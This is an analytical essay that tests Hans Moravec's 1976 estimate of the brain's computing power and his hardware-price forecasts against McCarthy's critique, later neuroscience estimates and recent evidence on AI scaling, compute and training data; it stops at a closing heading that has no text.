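For *Mind Children*, Moravec recalculated the retina's computing power more carefully. He counted only the results that leave the eye, so he no longer needed a thousand layers of cortex. Each of the million fibers in the optic nerve carries about ten results a second, such as whether its patch of the image contains an edge or movement. A program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second.

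Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain was harder. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec chose "a compromise factor of 10,000", which gave 10 trillion instructions a second. In 2004 he recalled using only the neuron count, but that would have given one trillion.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used volume instead, multiplying the same billion instructions a second by 100,000 to get 100 trillion. His total rose tenfold only because he changed the multiplier. It allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second, but he thought an efficient program could imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does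 together.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions for each, so he rated the machine at about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

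In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina could stand in for the rest of the brain, because it is highly specialized and nearly flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also thought Moravec should have scaled by neurons instead of volume. Sandberg wrote that using volume made the estimate ten to a hundred times too small, but scaling by neurons lowers it by that amount. His own rough calculation gave 10^16 instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He assumed 100 million columns of cortex, each connected to one percent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. He then allowed 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal.

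Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons with the resources needed for one large one, so it should maximize computing per unit of volume. He also rejected Sandberg's method of counting signals because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". This is a good objection to his own 1976 calculation, which counted how often neurons could switch. Carlsmith illustrates the danger of such counts with the V100, a chip widely used for AI. It performs about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second, but someone who did not know how it worked might estimate 2 × 10^19 from its transistors.

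Ralph Merkle had made a similar retina calculation in *Brain limits* (1989). He assumed that the retina repeats its operations a hundred times a second instead of ten, and he scaled up by a factor of 100 to 10,000. His result was between 10^12 and 10^14 operations a second, which he thought agreed well with Moravec's. But the two men used nearly the same method, so their agreement does little to confirm the result.

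Some sources cite *Mind Children* (1988) for 100 trillion instead of 10 trillion. Carlsmith gives the book's figure as 10^14 calculations a second, while Nagle (1990), in *Building a brain, revisited*, a post to an online discussion group, gives it as 10^14 bits a second. The confusion may have arisen because bits and instructions are different units.

### Newer evidence on neurons and the retina

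Moravec's estimate of 40 billion neurons in the human brain was too low. Carlsmith puts the number at around 100 billion, though his figures for the cerebellum, a part of the brain important for controlling movement, imply about 86 billion. He gives the cerebellum about 69 billion neurons, or roughly 80 percent of the total. By Moravec's 1976 method, a brain with 86 billion neurons would be about ten million times as powerful as a PDP-10. The cerebellum also shows that a neuron count is a poor guide to intelligence. A very small number of people do not have one, and some of them reportedly have only mildly impaired intelligence, although by Moravec's measure they would lack four-fifths of the usual computing power.

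Moravec's retina figure has held up less well, at least as a measure of everything the retina does. Neuroscientists have found that the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Barak Pearlmutter, an expert whom Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's numbers for robot vision to be accurate, so the problem is mainly the retinal functions Moravec left out.

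Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict the signals that the retina sends to the brain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) did this with cells from salamanders, and Batty and colleagues (2017) with cells from primates. Carlsmith estimated that the salamander network would need 10^13 operations a second for a whole human retina and the primate network 10^14. Both are far above Moravec's 10^9. He then scaled all three figures up to the whole brain in several ways, with these results in operations a second:

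| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's retina figure | From the two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Synapses (connections between neurons) | 100,000 to 1 million times | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |

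The networks probably use more computation than finding edges and movement requires. Their builders had a different goal, to reproduce the signals of particular cells, and did not look for the smallest network that would work. Carlsmith was also unsure how to extend the networks from a few cells to a million. He therefore treated the higher figures as only weak evidence.

The biggest challenge to Moravec's 1976 assumptions is to his treatment of the single neuron as an on-off switch. Neurons receive signals through branching fibers called dendrites, which can do some processing of their own. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each to predict the model neuron's firing to the millisecond. Carlsmith calculated that running this network takes about 2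 × 10^10 operations a second, so 100 billion neurons would require 2 × 10^21. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

A neuron may do less useful computing than the network that predicts it. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, gave another reason for doubt. Because dendrites branch like a tree, signals can combine in only a limited number of places. In Carlsmith's simplified example, adding up 1,000 inputs and computing whether the neuron fires takes 1,010 operations. Computing an output for each of ten dendrites as well raises the total only to 1,120. The increase may not stay this small if a program has to recalculate every dendrite at each instant,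 even when no signals arrive.

Carlsmith thought that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would plausibly be enough to match a human brain's abilities, given the right software. He considered 10^15 more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at less than 10 percent. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a much wider range in 2008, estimating that emulating a brain might take anywhere from 10^15 to 10^43 operations a second, depending on how much detail the emulation needs.

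If one operation is roughly one PDP-10 instruction, Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second equal a billion PDP-10s, a thousand times more than the million Moravec allowed in 1976. Moravec could still be right, because Carlsmith was looking for a sufficient amount, and a program that works differently from a brain might need much less. But his estimate was optimistic, even though many of his contemporaries had thought it far too high.

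## The claim that computing power was the missing ingredient

Even if a PDP-10 really was a million times weaker than a brain, that need not have been what was holding AI back. A faster computer is of little use to someone who does not know what program to run on it. In the 1976 essay, Moravec moved quickly among several claims about computing power, some much stronger than others:

- Existing computers were too slow to see, hear or reason as well as people do.
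- Researchers already knew methods that would solve most AI problems on a fast enough computer.
- Faster computers would help researchers find better methods sooner.
- Researchers could build an intelligent machine without first working out a theory of intelligence.

A computer can be far too slow for a job while the known methods are also far too weak, so evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

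Moravec's boldest claim about computing power was that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which rely on a great deal of calculation instead of ingenuity, but that existing computers made them impractical. He repeated this claim in the Analog manuscript. He did not list the solutions. He thought researchers were spending their time looking for solutions that needed less computation, without any evidence that these existed.

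Moravec's more careful argument was that computing power would help research. With faster computers, people could run competing schemes and see which worked best. Compilers could spend longer producing efficient code, which would save programmers' time, and programs for symbolic mathematics could help with theory. Researchers would then use the results to improve their tools, so the early systems would be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement".

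### Why researchers avoided the subject

According to Moravec, many people in the early days of AI suspected that their computers were much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. Computers then improved tenfold every five years, but the results in AI were "embarrassingly sparse". Researchers stopped discussing computing power, when they might have concluded that they still needed far more of it. Moravec attributed their silence to fear of losing funds, wishful thinking and a feeling that nothing could be done anyway. In the Analog manuscript he added that the silence was one reason AI researchers had settled for weaker computers than necessary.

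Moravec also blamed "scientific snobbery". He thought many of the field's most influential people wanted to find the laws of intelligence first and expected building intelligent machines to be trivial afterwards. They looked down on the idea that the problems were mostly of scale and complexity, which engineers could solve bit by bit. Moravec asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had started by looking for universal laws of rocket construction. The comparison is a little unfair, since rocket engineers could already calculate orbits from Newton's mechanics and AI researchers had nothing similar.

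Moravec named no one and gave no evidence about his colleagues' motives, but the preference for theory did exist. In *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, a draft encyclopedia article, McCarthy (1978) described the scientific part of the field as discovering which "intellectual mechanisms" various problems require. He also included engineering, which he described as writing programs and building machines.

### McCarthy's reply

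McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* begins by questioning the essay's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough.

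These opinions are compatible if AI lacked the right ideas. No amount of computing power would be enough without them, but a PDP-10 might be enough once they were found. McCarthy still thought so decades later, when he wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a set of answers for the general reader, that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

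He did concede in 1976 that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase in computing power. A program that would run on a slow computer might still be much easier to discover on a fast one.

McCarthy called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and proposed a test using Moravec's own figures. At a thousand operations per picture and 160 seconds per operation, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to do everything the visual system does to one picture. McCarthy estimated that the newer KL-10 model would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. He noted that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time, and argued that Moravec should therefore have been able to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision if one existed.

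McCarthy was also generous, because these figures leave out Moravec's discount for operations that a program can skip. That discount was a factor of 16 after rounding, and McCarthy thought it should be larger. Even 16 would cut the 44 hours to less than three.

People see ten pictures a second, but they can also recognize what is in a single photograph, and a computer that is a million times too slow should still be able to do that once, slowly. Nobody could make it do so because nobody knew which thousand operations to apply. Moravec could have replied that the computer also had too little memory, and the 1976 essay does mention storage as a constraint. At six bits a point, a picture of a million points would have taken up almost two-thirds of the memory, but a disk could have held whatever did not fit, though the work would have taken longer.

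### The Cart and slow experiments

Moravec's best evidence came from the Stanford Cart. Its programs took minutes to process each picture, so he needed hours to find out whether a change had helped. He had already written them to compute only what they needed to track objects and judge distances. At five minutes a picture, a trial of 30 pictures would take two and a half hours. Some of his more promising ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, and at 100 times slower the same trial would take more than ten days.

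The Cart example is good evidence that computing power limited research. Moravec thought some of the ideas he could not try were almost certain to improve the Cart's program for avoiding obstacles. But he did not suggest that any of them would have given the Cart human-level vision, so the example does not support his claim about known solutions.

It does suggest a better answer to McCarthy's test, which is that a brute-force vision program might have been feasible to run once but hopeless to develop. A researcher trying to discover the thousand operations by trial and error, using 30 pictures for each attempt at 44 hours a picture, would have needed almost eight weeks per attempt.

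### What happened when the power arrived

The AI systems that now come closest to human abilities are neural networks, which programmers train on examples instead of writing out the rules. The computers of 1976 could not have run them in any useful sense. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, according to Scott Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). A PDP-10 would have needed about three billion years to perform that many.

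Using a trained model would have been hardly more practical. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If a PDP-10 could store them all and needed only one instruction for each, it would take 58 days to produce one word or part of a word. Many models use only some of their parameters at a time, which would shorten the wait, but not nearly enough to make it practical. This does not refute McCarthy's opinion that a sufficiently clever program could manage with a PDP-10, but nobody has written one in the fifty years since.

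More computing power has not been enough by itself, either. A single V100 chip, released in 2017, performs about a hundred times as many operations a second as the million PDP-10s that Moravec thought would match a brain. Yet it took several more years, new methods and many thousands of chips to produce the models of 2026. The research group Epoch AI reports in *AI software progress* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the group's index of mathematical ability in September. *Our latest work* reports that two months later Epoch AI gave its own work tasks to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

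The methods for computer chess were largely known in 1976. Programs already searched through possible moves, and Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, attributes Kasparov's defeat in 1997 to massive, deep search. Most computer chess researchers were dismayed, because they had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Moravec was right that computing power was the missing ingredient for this one problem, though the winning approach also needed special hardware and software.

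Moravec's claim was wrong for language. Today's language models use the Transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the LSTM, an older type that reads text one word at a time. The paper estimates that by 2023 better methods had cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 3,360, compared with an LSTM of the kind available in 2012. An older method might therefore reach the same performance with enough computing power, at least in theory. But even the LSTM dates from the 1990s, and Moravec was writing about methods that people already had in 1976.

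His claim that power speeds up research has held up much better. The smallest comparisons that Gundlach and colleagues discuss involve training runs of about 10^15 operations, each of which would have taken a PDP-10 32 years. Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published rules for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data. Later work found that the rules put too little into data, partly because the researchers had derived them from small models, and a team at DeepMind corrected them in 2022. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho cites a finding by Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, that many new methods work well at small scale but badly at large scale. Researchers need large computers to find out which methods these are.

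Moravec's expectation that computers would help to improve themselves is also coming true. Epoch AI measured how often contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed pieces of code that would take very high effort. The share of working days on which they did so rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later.

Moravec was mostly right about theory as well. Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, thinks that general methods able to use more computing have beaten the alternatives over 70 years of AI research. He thinks researchers often go wrong by assuming that the amount of computing they have will stay the same. They then build in human knowledge, which helps only for the short time until much more computing becomes available. This is close to Moravec's complaint of 1976. The main difference is that Sutton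 recommends methods that improve as computers do, so his advice does not require anyone to have a solution already.

Developers rely on scaling laws, which predict how a model will improve with more computing and data. But researchers found these laws by training models and measuring the results, much as Moravec wanted, rather than by deriving them from a theory of intelligence. McCarthy might have answered that the point was to understand intelligence, and in that respect the success of large models has settled less than it seems to.

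### Hardware, methods and data

Several groups have tried to measure how much of the recent progress came from more computing power and how much from better methods. They disagree, partly because they count different things.

The result most favorable to Moravec is in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to computing. The study covers 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for AI models, to its training computing, release period and developer. Every tenfold increase in computing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50 percent to 69 percent. The best model of the last period used almost 5,000 times as much training computing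 as the best of the first, while improvements shared by all developers made computing only 7.5 times as effective.

Methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest score on the exam fell by a factor of 50. Mertens and colleagues also found that some developers used their computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

Other estimates give methods a larger share. Alexander reports figures from Epoch AI for 2020 to 2025 in which the computing power used for training grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency grew threefold. Since the two multiply, each contributed roughly half. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He includes gains from better data and from the training that developers do after a model has learned from its main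 body of text. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak, since companies often do not disclose how much computing power they used. According to Epoch AI, the recent shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

Gundlach and colleagues found that hardware and methods are hard to separate. They trained small models, removed improvements such as newer activation functions one at a time, and measured how much more computing the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Most of the 3,360-fold gain came from the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data, which together account for a factor of 1,309. That is 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms, which are used because the gains multiply.

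Both save much more computation on a large computer. The switch from LSTMs cut the computation needed by a factor of about 8 in the smallest comparison, 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023. For a researcher limited to 10^16 operations, all the progress in methods since 2012 might amount to a factor of only 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years. If this is right, much of what looks like progress in methods depended on bigger computers. The estimate relies on a long extrapolation, though, because the researchers' largest LSTM runs were about 100,000 times smaller than the 2023 models to which they applied the result.

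Moravec left out a third ingredient, data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) describes an experiment with seven model designs and seven public collections of text, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of these and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better text improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing would have, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Patel and Han still think work on model design mattered, mainly because it kept long training runs from breaking down and so made much larger amounts of computing usable. They also suspect that large models gain less from carefully selected text than the small ones they tested.

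In 1976 nobody had a collection of digital text remotely comparable to the web. A researcher given a million PDP-10s and the design of a Transformer would still have had very little to train it on.

### The cost of training a mind

Moravec estimated how much computing power a mind needs to run, but not how much computing it would take to produce one. In the Analog essay he assumed that software development "keeps pace" with hardware, which he thought reasonable because big computers are such good programming aids. This was a natural assumption when people wrote AI programs by hand, but for neural networks it leaves out most of the computing needed to create them.

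The omission is large. A million PDP-10s would execute a trillion instructions a second. At one instruction per operation, they would need about 3,200 years to train GPT-3, a model far from human equivalence. Even a computer performing 10^15 operations a second, which Carlsmith estimates is probably enough to match a brain, would need more than three years for the same training.

A machine that learned as efficiently as a child would take much less computation to train. Eighteen years at a trillion instructions a second comes to less than 10^21 instructions, under a hundredth of what GPT-3 took. But current models need far more examples than people do. Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words and word fragments, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many.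 The gap is also large in driving, the problem Moravec worked on with the Cart. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and even if all sixteen years of earlier experience count as practice, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

One explanation is that evolution has already done most of our training. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the parameters of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Evolution may have given us a good way of learning, but each brain still has to do the learning itself. Another is that we learn mostly from sights and sounds, but people born blind or deaf are no less intelligent.

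Larger models learn from fewer examples, but Patel calculates that increasing their size cannot close the gap with people. In the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, part of a model's error comes from having too few parameters and part from having too little data. An infinitely large model would eliminate only the first part, so it would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same performance. People need thousands to millions of times less data than current models.

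In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra took the step that Moravec had skipped, using estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast how much computing it would take to train a machine with human-level abilities. Alexander concludes that Cotra predicted the growth of spending and the price of computing quite well but expected methods to improve by only 30 percent a year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Together with some smaller errors, this led Cotra to expect the combined effect of computing and methods to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates produce increases of 600-fold and 140,000-fold. Cotra's choice of comparison with the brain mattered much less, since the forecast hardly changed when Alexander considered only the most plausible one.

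Training a model is expensive, but the developer can then copy it onto any number of computers. Patel points out that companies can afford to be very wasteful in training because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. The million-dollar computer Moravec imagined is comparable to the hardware for running one copy of a model that someone would first have had to pay to train.

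## The forecast that the gap would close in ten years

Moravec expected a computer with the processing power of a brain to cost a million dollars by about 1986. This date depended on the price of small computers in 1976, a guess at how fast that price would fall, and a design that would let many cheap processors work on one problem.

### The price curve

In the 1976 essay, Moravec charted the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 in 1950 to $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965, when transistors came as parts of integrated circuits. In the $5 pocket calculator of 1976, each transistor cost about 0.05 cents. The price had fallen 200,000-fold in 26 years, or tenfold every 4.9 years, so his summary of a tenfold fall every five years was accurate.

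Moravec expected the price of computing to fall faster than the past trend implied. He thought prices dropped faster when a product reached a mass market, because manufacturers then competed harder and produced in bulk. This had happened with transistor radios and was happening with calculators and digital watches. Small processors were about to go into stoves, washing machines and cars, and he thought the effect would be even stronger for them. He therefore expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper in the next five years and ten times cheaper in the five after that, or a thousand times cheaper in all.

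For a starting price he chose the LSI-11, a small processor that sold for under $500 in large quantities. Another $500 would buy extra memory, and the result would be "somewhat less powerful than the KA-10". The forecast then takes two lines:

- In 1976, $1,000,000 ÷ $1,000 = 1,000 machines.
- In 1986, 1,000 × 100 × 10 = the equivalent of 1,000,000 machines.

The hundredfold fall in price is the weakest step in Moravec's forecast. None of the products on his chart had become cheaper that fast. The price per bit of memory chips fell tenfold between 1972 and 1975, a pace that would give a 46-fold fall in five years. Small computers mattered most for the forecast, and their price had fallen only tenfold every six years, from $100,000 in 1962 to $10,000 in 1968 and $1,000 in 1974. Without the hundredfold fall, a million dollars would have bought 100,000 PDP-10s in 1986 and a million of them in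 1991.

The starting price was also optimistic. It covered a processor and memory but no disk. If Moravec was counting memory in 16-bit words, the machine had about 590,000 bits, a sixteenth of the KA-10's memory.

In the Analog essay, Moravec added that another 15 years should bring the hardware "into the pocket calculator price range", but his rates don't support this. If prices fell tenfold every five years, 15 years would cut a million dollars to $1,000, the price of a four-function calculator in 1966. Reaching the $5 price of a 1976 calculator would take more than 26 years. Fifteen would be enough only if hundredfold bursts followed one another without a break. Moravec expected cheap robot labor to lower costs further, but he didn't say by how much.

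Moravec was right that chips would keep improving, which many engineers doubted. In his 1998 paper, he recalled many articles from the mid-1970s warning that this progress would soon end. Chips then held about ten thousand components, and their finest details were not much larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them. Manufacturers got past these limits with shorter wavelengths, lower voltages, better insulators and many other refinements. Extrapolating the trend served Moravec better than his knowledge of laboratory research, since magnetic bubble memory and superconducting switches, two of the technologies he had looked forward to in 1976, are not on his 1998 list of what made the difference.

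### A thousand processors and a sorting network

A million dollars' worth of small computers would not have been much use unless they could exchange data quickly. The simplest solution is a crossbar, which has a switch for every possible pair of sender and receiver, so its cost grows with the square of the number of computers. Connecting 1,024 computers takes over a million switches, and Moravec thought a crossbar economical only up to about a hundred computers. He chose instead a network that sorts messages, adapting a design that Batcher had published in 1968.

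The basic element compares two numbers. They arrive as streams of bits, most significant bit first, and the element passes both through until they differ. It then sends the stream with the 0 to the output for the smaller number and the stream with the 1 to the output for the larger, and keeps this connection until the message has passed. For example, 0110 and 0101 first differ at the third bit, so 0101 comes out as the smaller. Because the element never stores a whole message, Moravec could build it from about 20 logic gates, and it delays each message by only one bit.

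Batcher's method sorts by repeated merging. The elements first put messages into ordered pairs, then merge the pairs into ordered lists of four, those into lists of eight, and so on. Merging two lists into one of 2^k messages takes k layers of elements. A sorter for 1,024 (2^10) messages therefore has 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 layers.

Moravec's network sorts the processors' messages, merges in an equal number of blanks, swaps contents between the two and sorts everything again. For 1,024 processors, the parts are as follows:

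| Part | Layers | Elements | Chip packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter for 1,024 messages | 55 | 28,160 | 1,152 |
| Merger that adds 1,024 blanks | 11 | 11,264 | 384 |
| Sorter for all 2,048 | 66 | 67,584 | 2,688 |
| Total | 132 | 107,008 | 4,224 |

Moravec gave the same total of 4,224 packages in 1976, but he put the depth of the network at 110 layers. That is twice 55, so he had apparently counted two sorters for 1,024 messages, leaving out the merger and forgetting that the second sorter also has to handle the blanks. He made the same mistake for a million processors, where he gave 420 layers instead of 462. He corrected it in *Fully Interconnecting Multiple Computers with Pipelined Sorting Nets* (Moravec 1978), which gave 107,008 elements and 133 stages of delay. The extra stage is presumably the swap.

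The mistake hardly affects the speed. Moravec added 110 layers, a 70-bit message and 20 bits of delay at the swap to get 200 bit times. At 100 million bits a second, a message would arrive two microseconds after its sender began transmitting, or 2.2 microseconds with 132 layers. In the later paper he still promised delivery in under two microseconds, but for 50-bit messages.

Moravec's main improvement on Batcher's design was to keep the whole network busy. In Batcher's version, messages traveled back through the elements they had come through, so the network could handle only one batch at a time. Moravec used a little over twice as many elements, all carrying messages in one direction, so a new batch could follow right behind the last. Each processor could send a message every half microsecond, and the network would cost about as much as the computers it connected.

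A message delay of two microseconds was short for a PDP-10, which executed about two instructions in that time. But for 1,024 processors to match a million PDP-10s, each would have to execute about a billion instructions a second, or about 2,000 during the delay. In the later paper, Moravec acknowledged that the delay could be a problem if processors used the network to reach a shared memory, and suggested giving each processor its own small memory for frequently used data. The machine would have been best at problems that divide into fairly large independent pieces.

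Moravec wanted programming languages to handle much of the division of work among processors. In his version of Lisp, the main language of AI research, a processor that had to evaluate a function with three arguments would pass each argument to a free processor and combine the answers. Those processors could pass on parts of their own work in the same way, so a search through a tree of possibilities would quickly spread across the machine. For languages that list commands in order, he proposed a vertical bar to mark commands that the computer could carry out at the same time.

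Supercomputers did go in this direction. By 1998 the most powerful ones contained thousands or tens of thousands of microprocessors.

### How the date moved

Moravec was already more cautious in the Endless Frontier essay of 1978, where he kept the million-fold gap but dropped the hundredfold burst. He started from the ten-million-dollar scientific computers of the day, each more powerful than 100 PDP-10s. Ten thousand of them would match a brain and cost $100 billion. The 1976 essay implies a hundredth of that cost, since a million small machines at $1,000 each come to $1 billion. With prices falling tenfold every five years, the cost would drop 10,000-fold in 20 years, so he expected a machine that matched a brain to cost ten million dollars by the 21st century. He also thought special-purpose circuits could bring the price of a human-equivalent machine down to a year's salary within twenty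 years.

Moravec later remembered his first forecast as more expensive than it was. In a 2004 note on how his predictions evolved, he recalled thinking that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could connect a million processors in about ten years "for a few billion dollars". The 1976 essay gives a price of one million dollars and doesn't mention an Apollo-scale effort. The two figures may describe different ways of getting the same machine. At 1976 prices, a million processors would have cost a billion dollars and the network roughly as much again, whereas the million-dollar version required waiting for prices to fall. He recalled that by the end of the 1970s it was clear there would be no Apollo program for AI, and he moved the date to about 20 years away, assuming an effort like that of the weapons laboratories.

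In *Mind Children*, Moravec raised the requirement to 10 trillion instructions a second. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach this speed before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers by 2030, if prices kept falling. In the 1998 paper he raised the requirement again, to 100 trillion, but still expected cheap machines to meet it in the 2020s, because prices had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had assumed.

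He also began to allow more time between the arrival of powerful enough hardware and the arrival of human-level machine intelligence. A summary of *Robot* (Moravec, 1999) gives 2040 for machines with human-level intelligence and 2050 for machines that surpass humans. In the *Scientific American* article "Rise of the Robots" (1999), Moravec expected robot brains to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050.

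The gap had barely closed. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, still described ordinary computers as a million times too weak. They had become at least a hundred times faster since the PDP-10, but his estimate of the brain's computing power had also risen a hundredfold. Three years later, Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, put the gap at a factor of 100,000 and thought 20 or 30 more years "at the present pace" would close it. This was cautious, since he said computers were doubling in power for a given price every year, and at that rate 17 years would have been enough.

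The 2003 article also updates his argument from the pace of evolution. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in 20 years. At that rate, robots should cover the remaining 350 million years of our ancestry in about 35 years, by 2038. Moravec had used the same rate in 1978, ten million years of evolution to one year of engineering, and arrived at 2010. But he had then expected machines to reach the level of "dumb vertebrates" by 1980, and in 2003 he put the best robots at about that level.

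| Text | Instructions a second | Price of the hardware | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | 1 trillion | $1 million | About 1986 |
| Analog essay | 1 trillion | $1 million, then the price of a pocket calculator | In 10 years, then 15 more |
| Endless Frontier essay (1978) | 1 trillion | $10 million | By the 21st century |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | $10 million, then $1,000 | Before 2010, then by 2030 |
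| 1998 paper | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 2020s |
| *Robot* (1999) | 100 trillion | $1,000 | Hardware by about 2030, human-level machines by 2040 |
| *Robots, After All* (2003) | 100 trillion | That of a personal computer | 2023 to 2033, with human-scale robot intelligence before 2050 |

### What a million dollars bought

Moravec's later writings contain enough prices to check the forecast. The 1998 paper covers the computers AI researchers bought in the 1980s, *Rise of the Robots* gives the price and speed of an Apple laptop, and the 2004 note describes a supercomputer Virginia Tech assembled from 1,100 Macintoshes for about six million dollars. In the table below, a million instructions a second counts as one PDP-10. The table also includes a recent graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which sold for $1,599 at launch and performs about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

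| Date | Machine | Cost of one PDP-10's power | PDP-10s for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 10 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 100 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1999 | Apple iBook | $3.20 | 310,000 |
| 2004 | Virginia Tech's Macintoshes | $0.60 | 1.7 million |
| 2022 | Nvidia RTX 4090 | $0.00002 | 52 billion |

In 1986, a million dollars bought the computing power of about a hundred PDP-10s, not a million. Even the Cray-2, one of the world's fastest supercomputers at the time, had the power of only about a thousand. A million dollars probably first bought the power of a million PDP-10s in 2001 or 2002, so the forecast was about fifteen years too early. Adjusting for inflation would move the date forward by a year or two. The comparison is rough, because the last two rows count arithmetic operations instead of instructions,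 and a graphics card needs a computer to run in.

The missing burst accounts for only part of the error, because Moravec also misjudged the starting point. In 1976 he thought that $1,000 already bought roughly the power of a PDP-10, but by the figures in his 1998 paper it did not do so until 1990, fourteen years later. He had taken the bulk price of a few parts and compared them loosely with a mainframe, whereas the later figure is for a complete computer. The thousandfold fall he had predicted for one decade took about eleven or twelve years from 1990.

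His later hardware forecasts were much more accurate. By 1998 supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could execute a few trillion instructions a second, so the ten-million-dollar machine forecast in the Endless Frontier essay arrived roughly on time. Virginia Tech's computer met the *Mind Children* target for supercomputers six years early and at a lower price. The RTX 4090 came close to his 1998 target of 100 trillion instructions a second for $1,000, though it cost more and is only one part of a computer.

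Moravec had also assumed that AI researchers would have a million dollars to spend on a machine. Instead, their budgets shrank about as fast as computers improved. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that researchers used ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s, million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Researchers got more computers, but the power available to each AI program stayed at about that of one PDP-10 from 1960 to 1990.

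There was a good economic reason for this. In 2003 Moravec pointed out that a robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. A million-dollar artificial mind would have had trouble recovering its cost unless it could do something people could not.

### What AI could do at those dates

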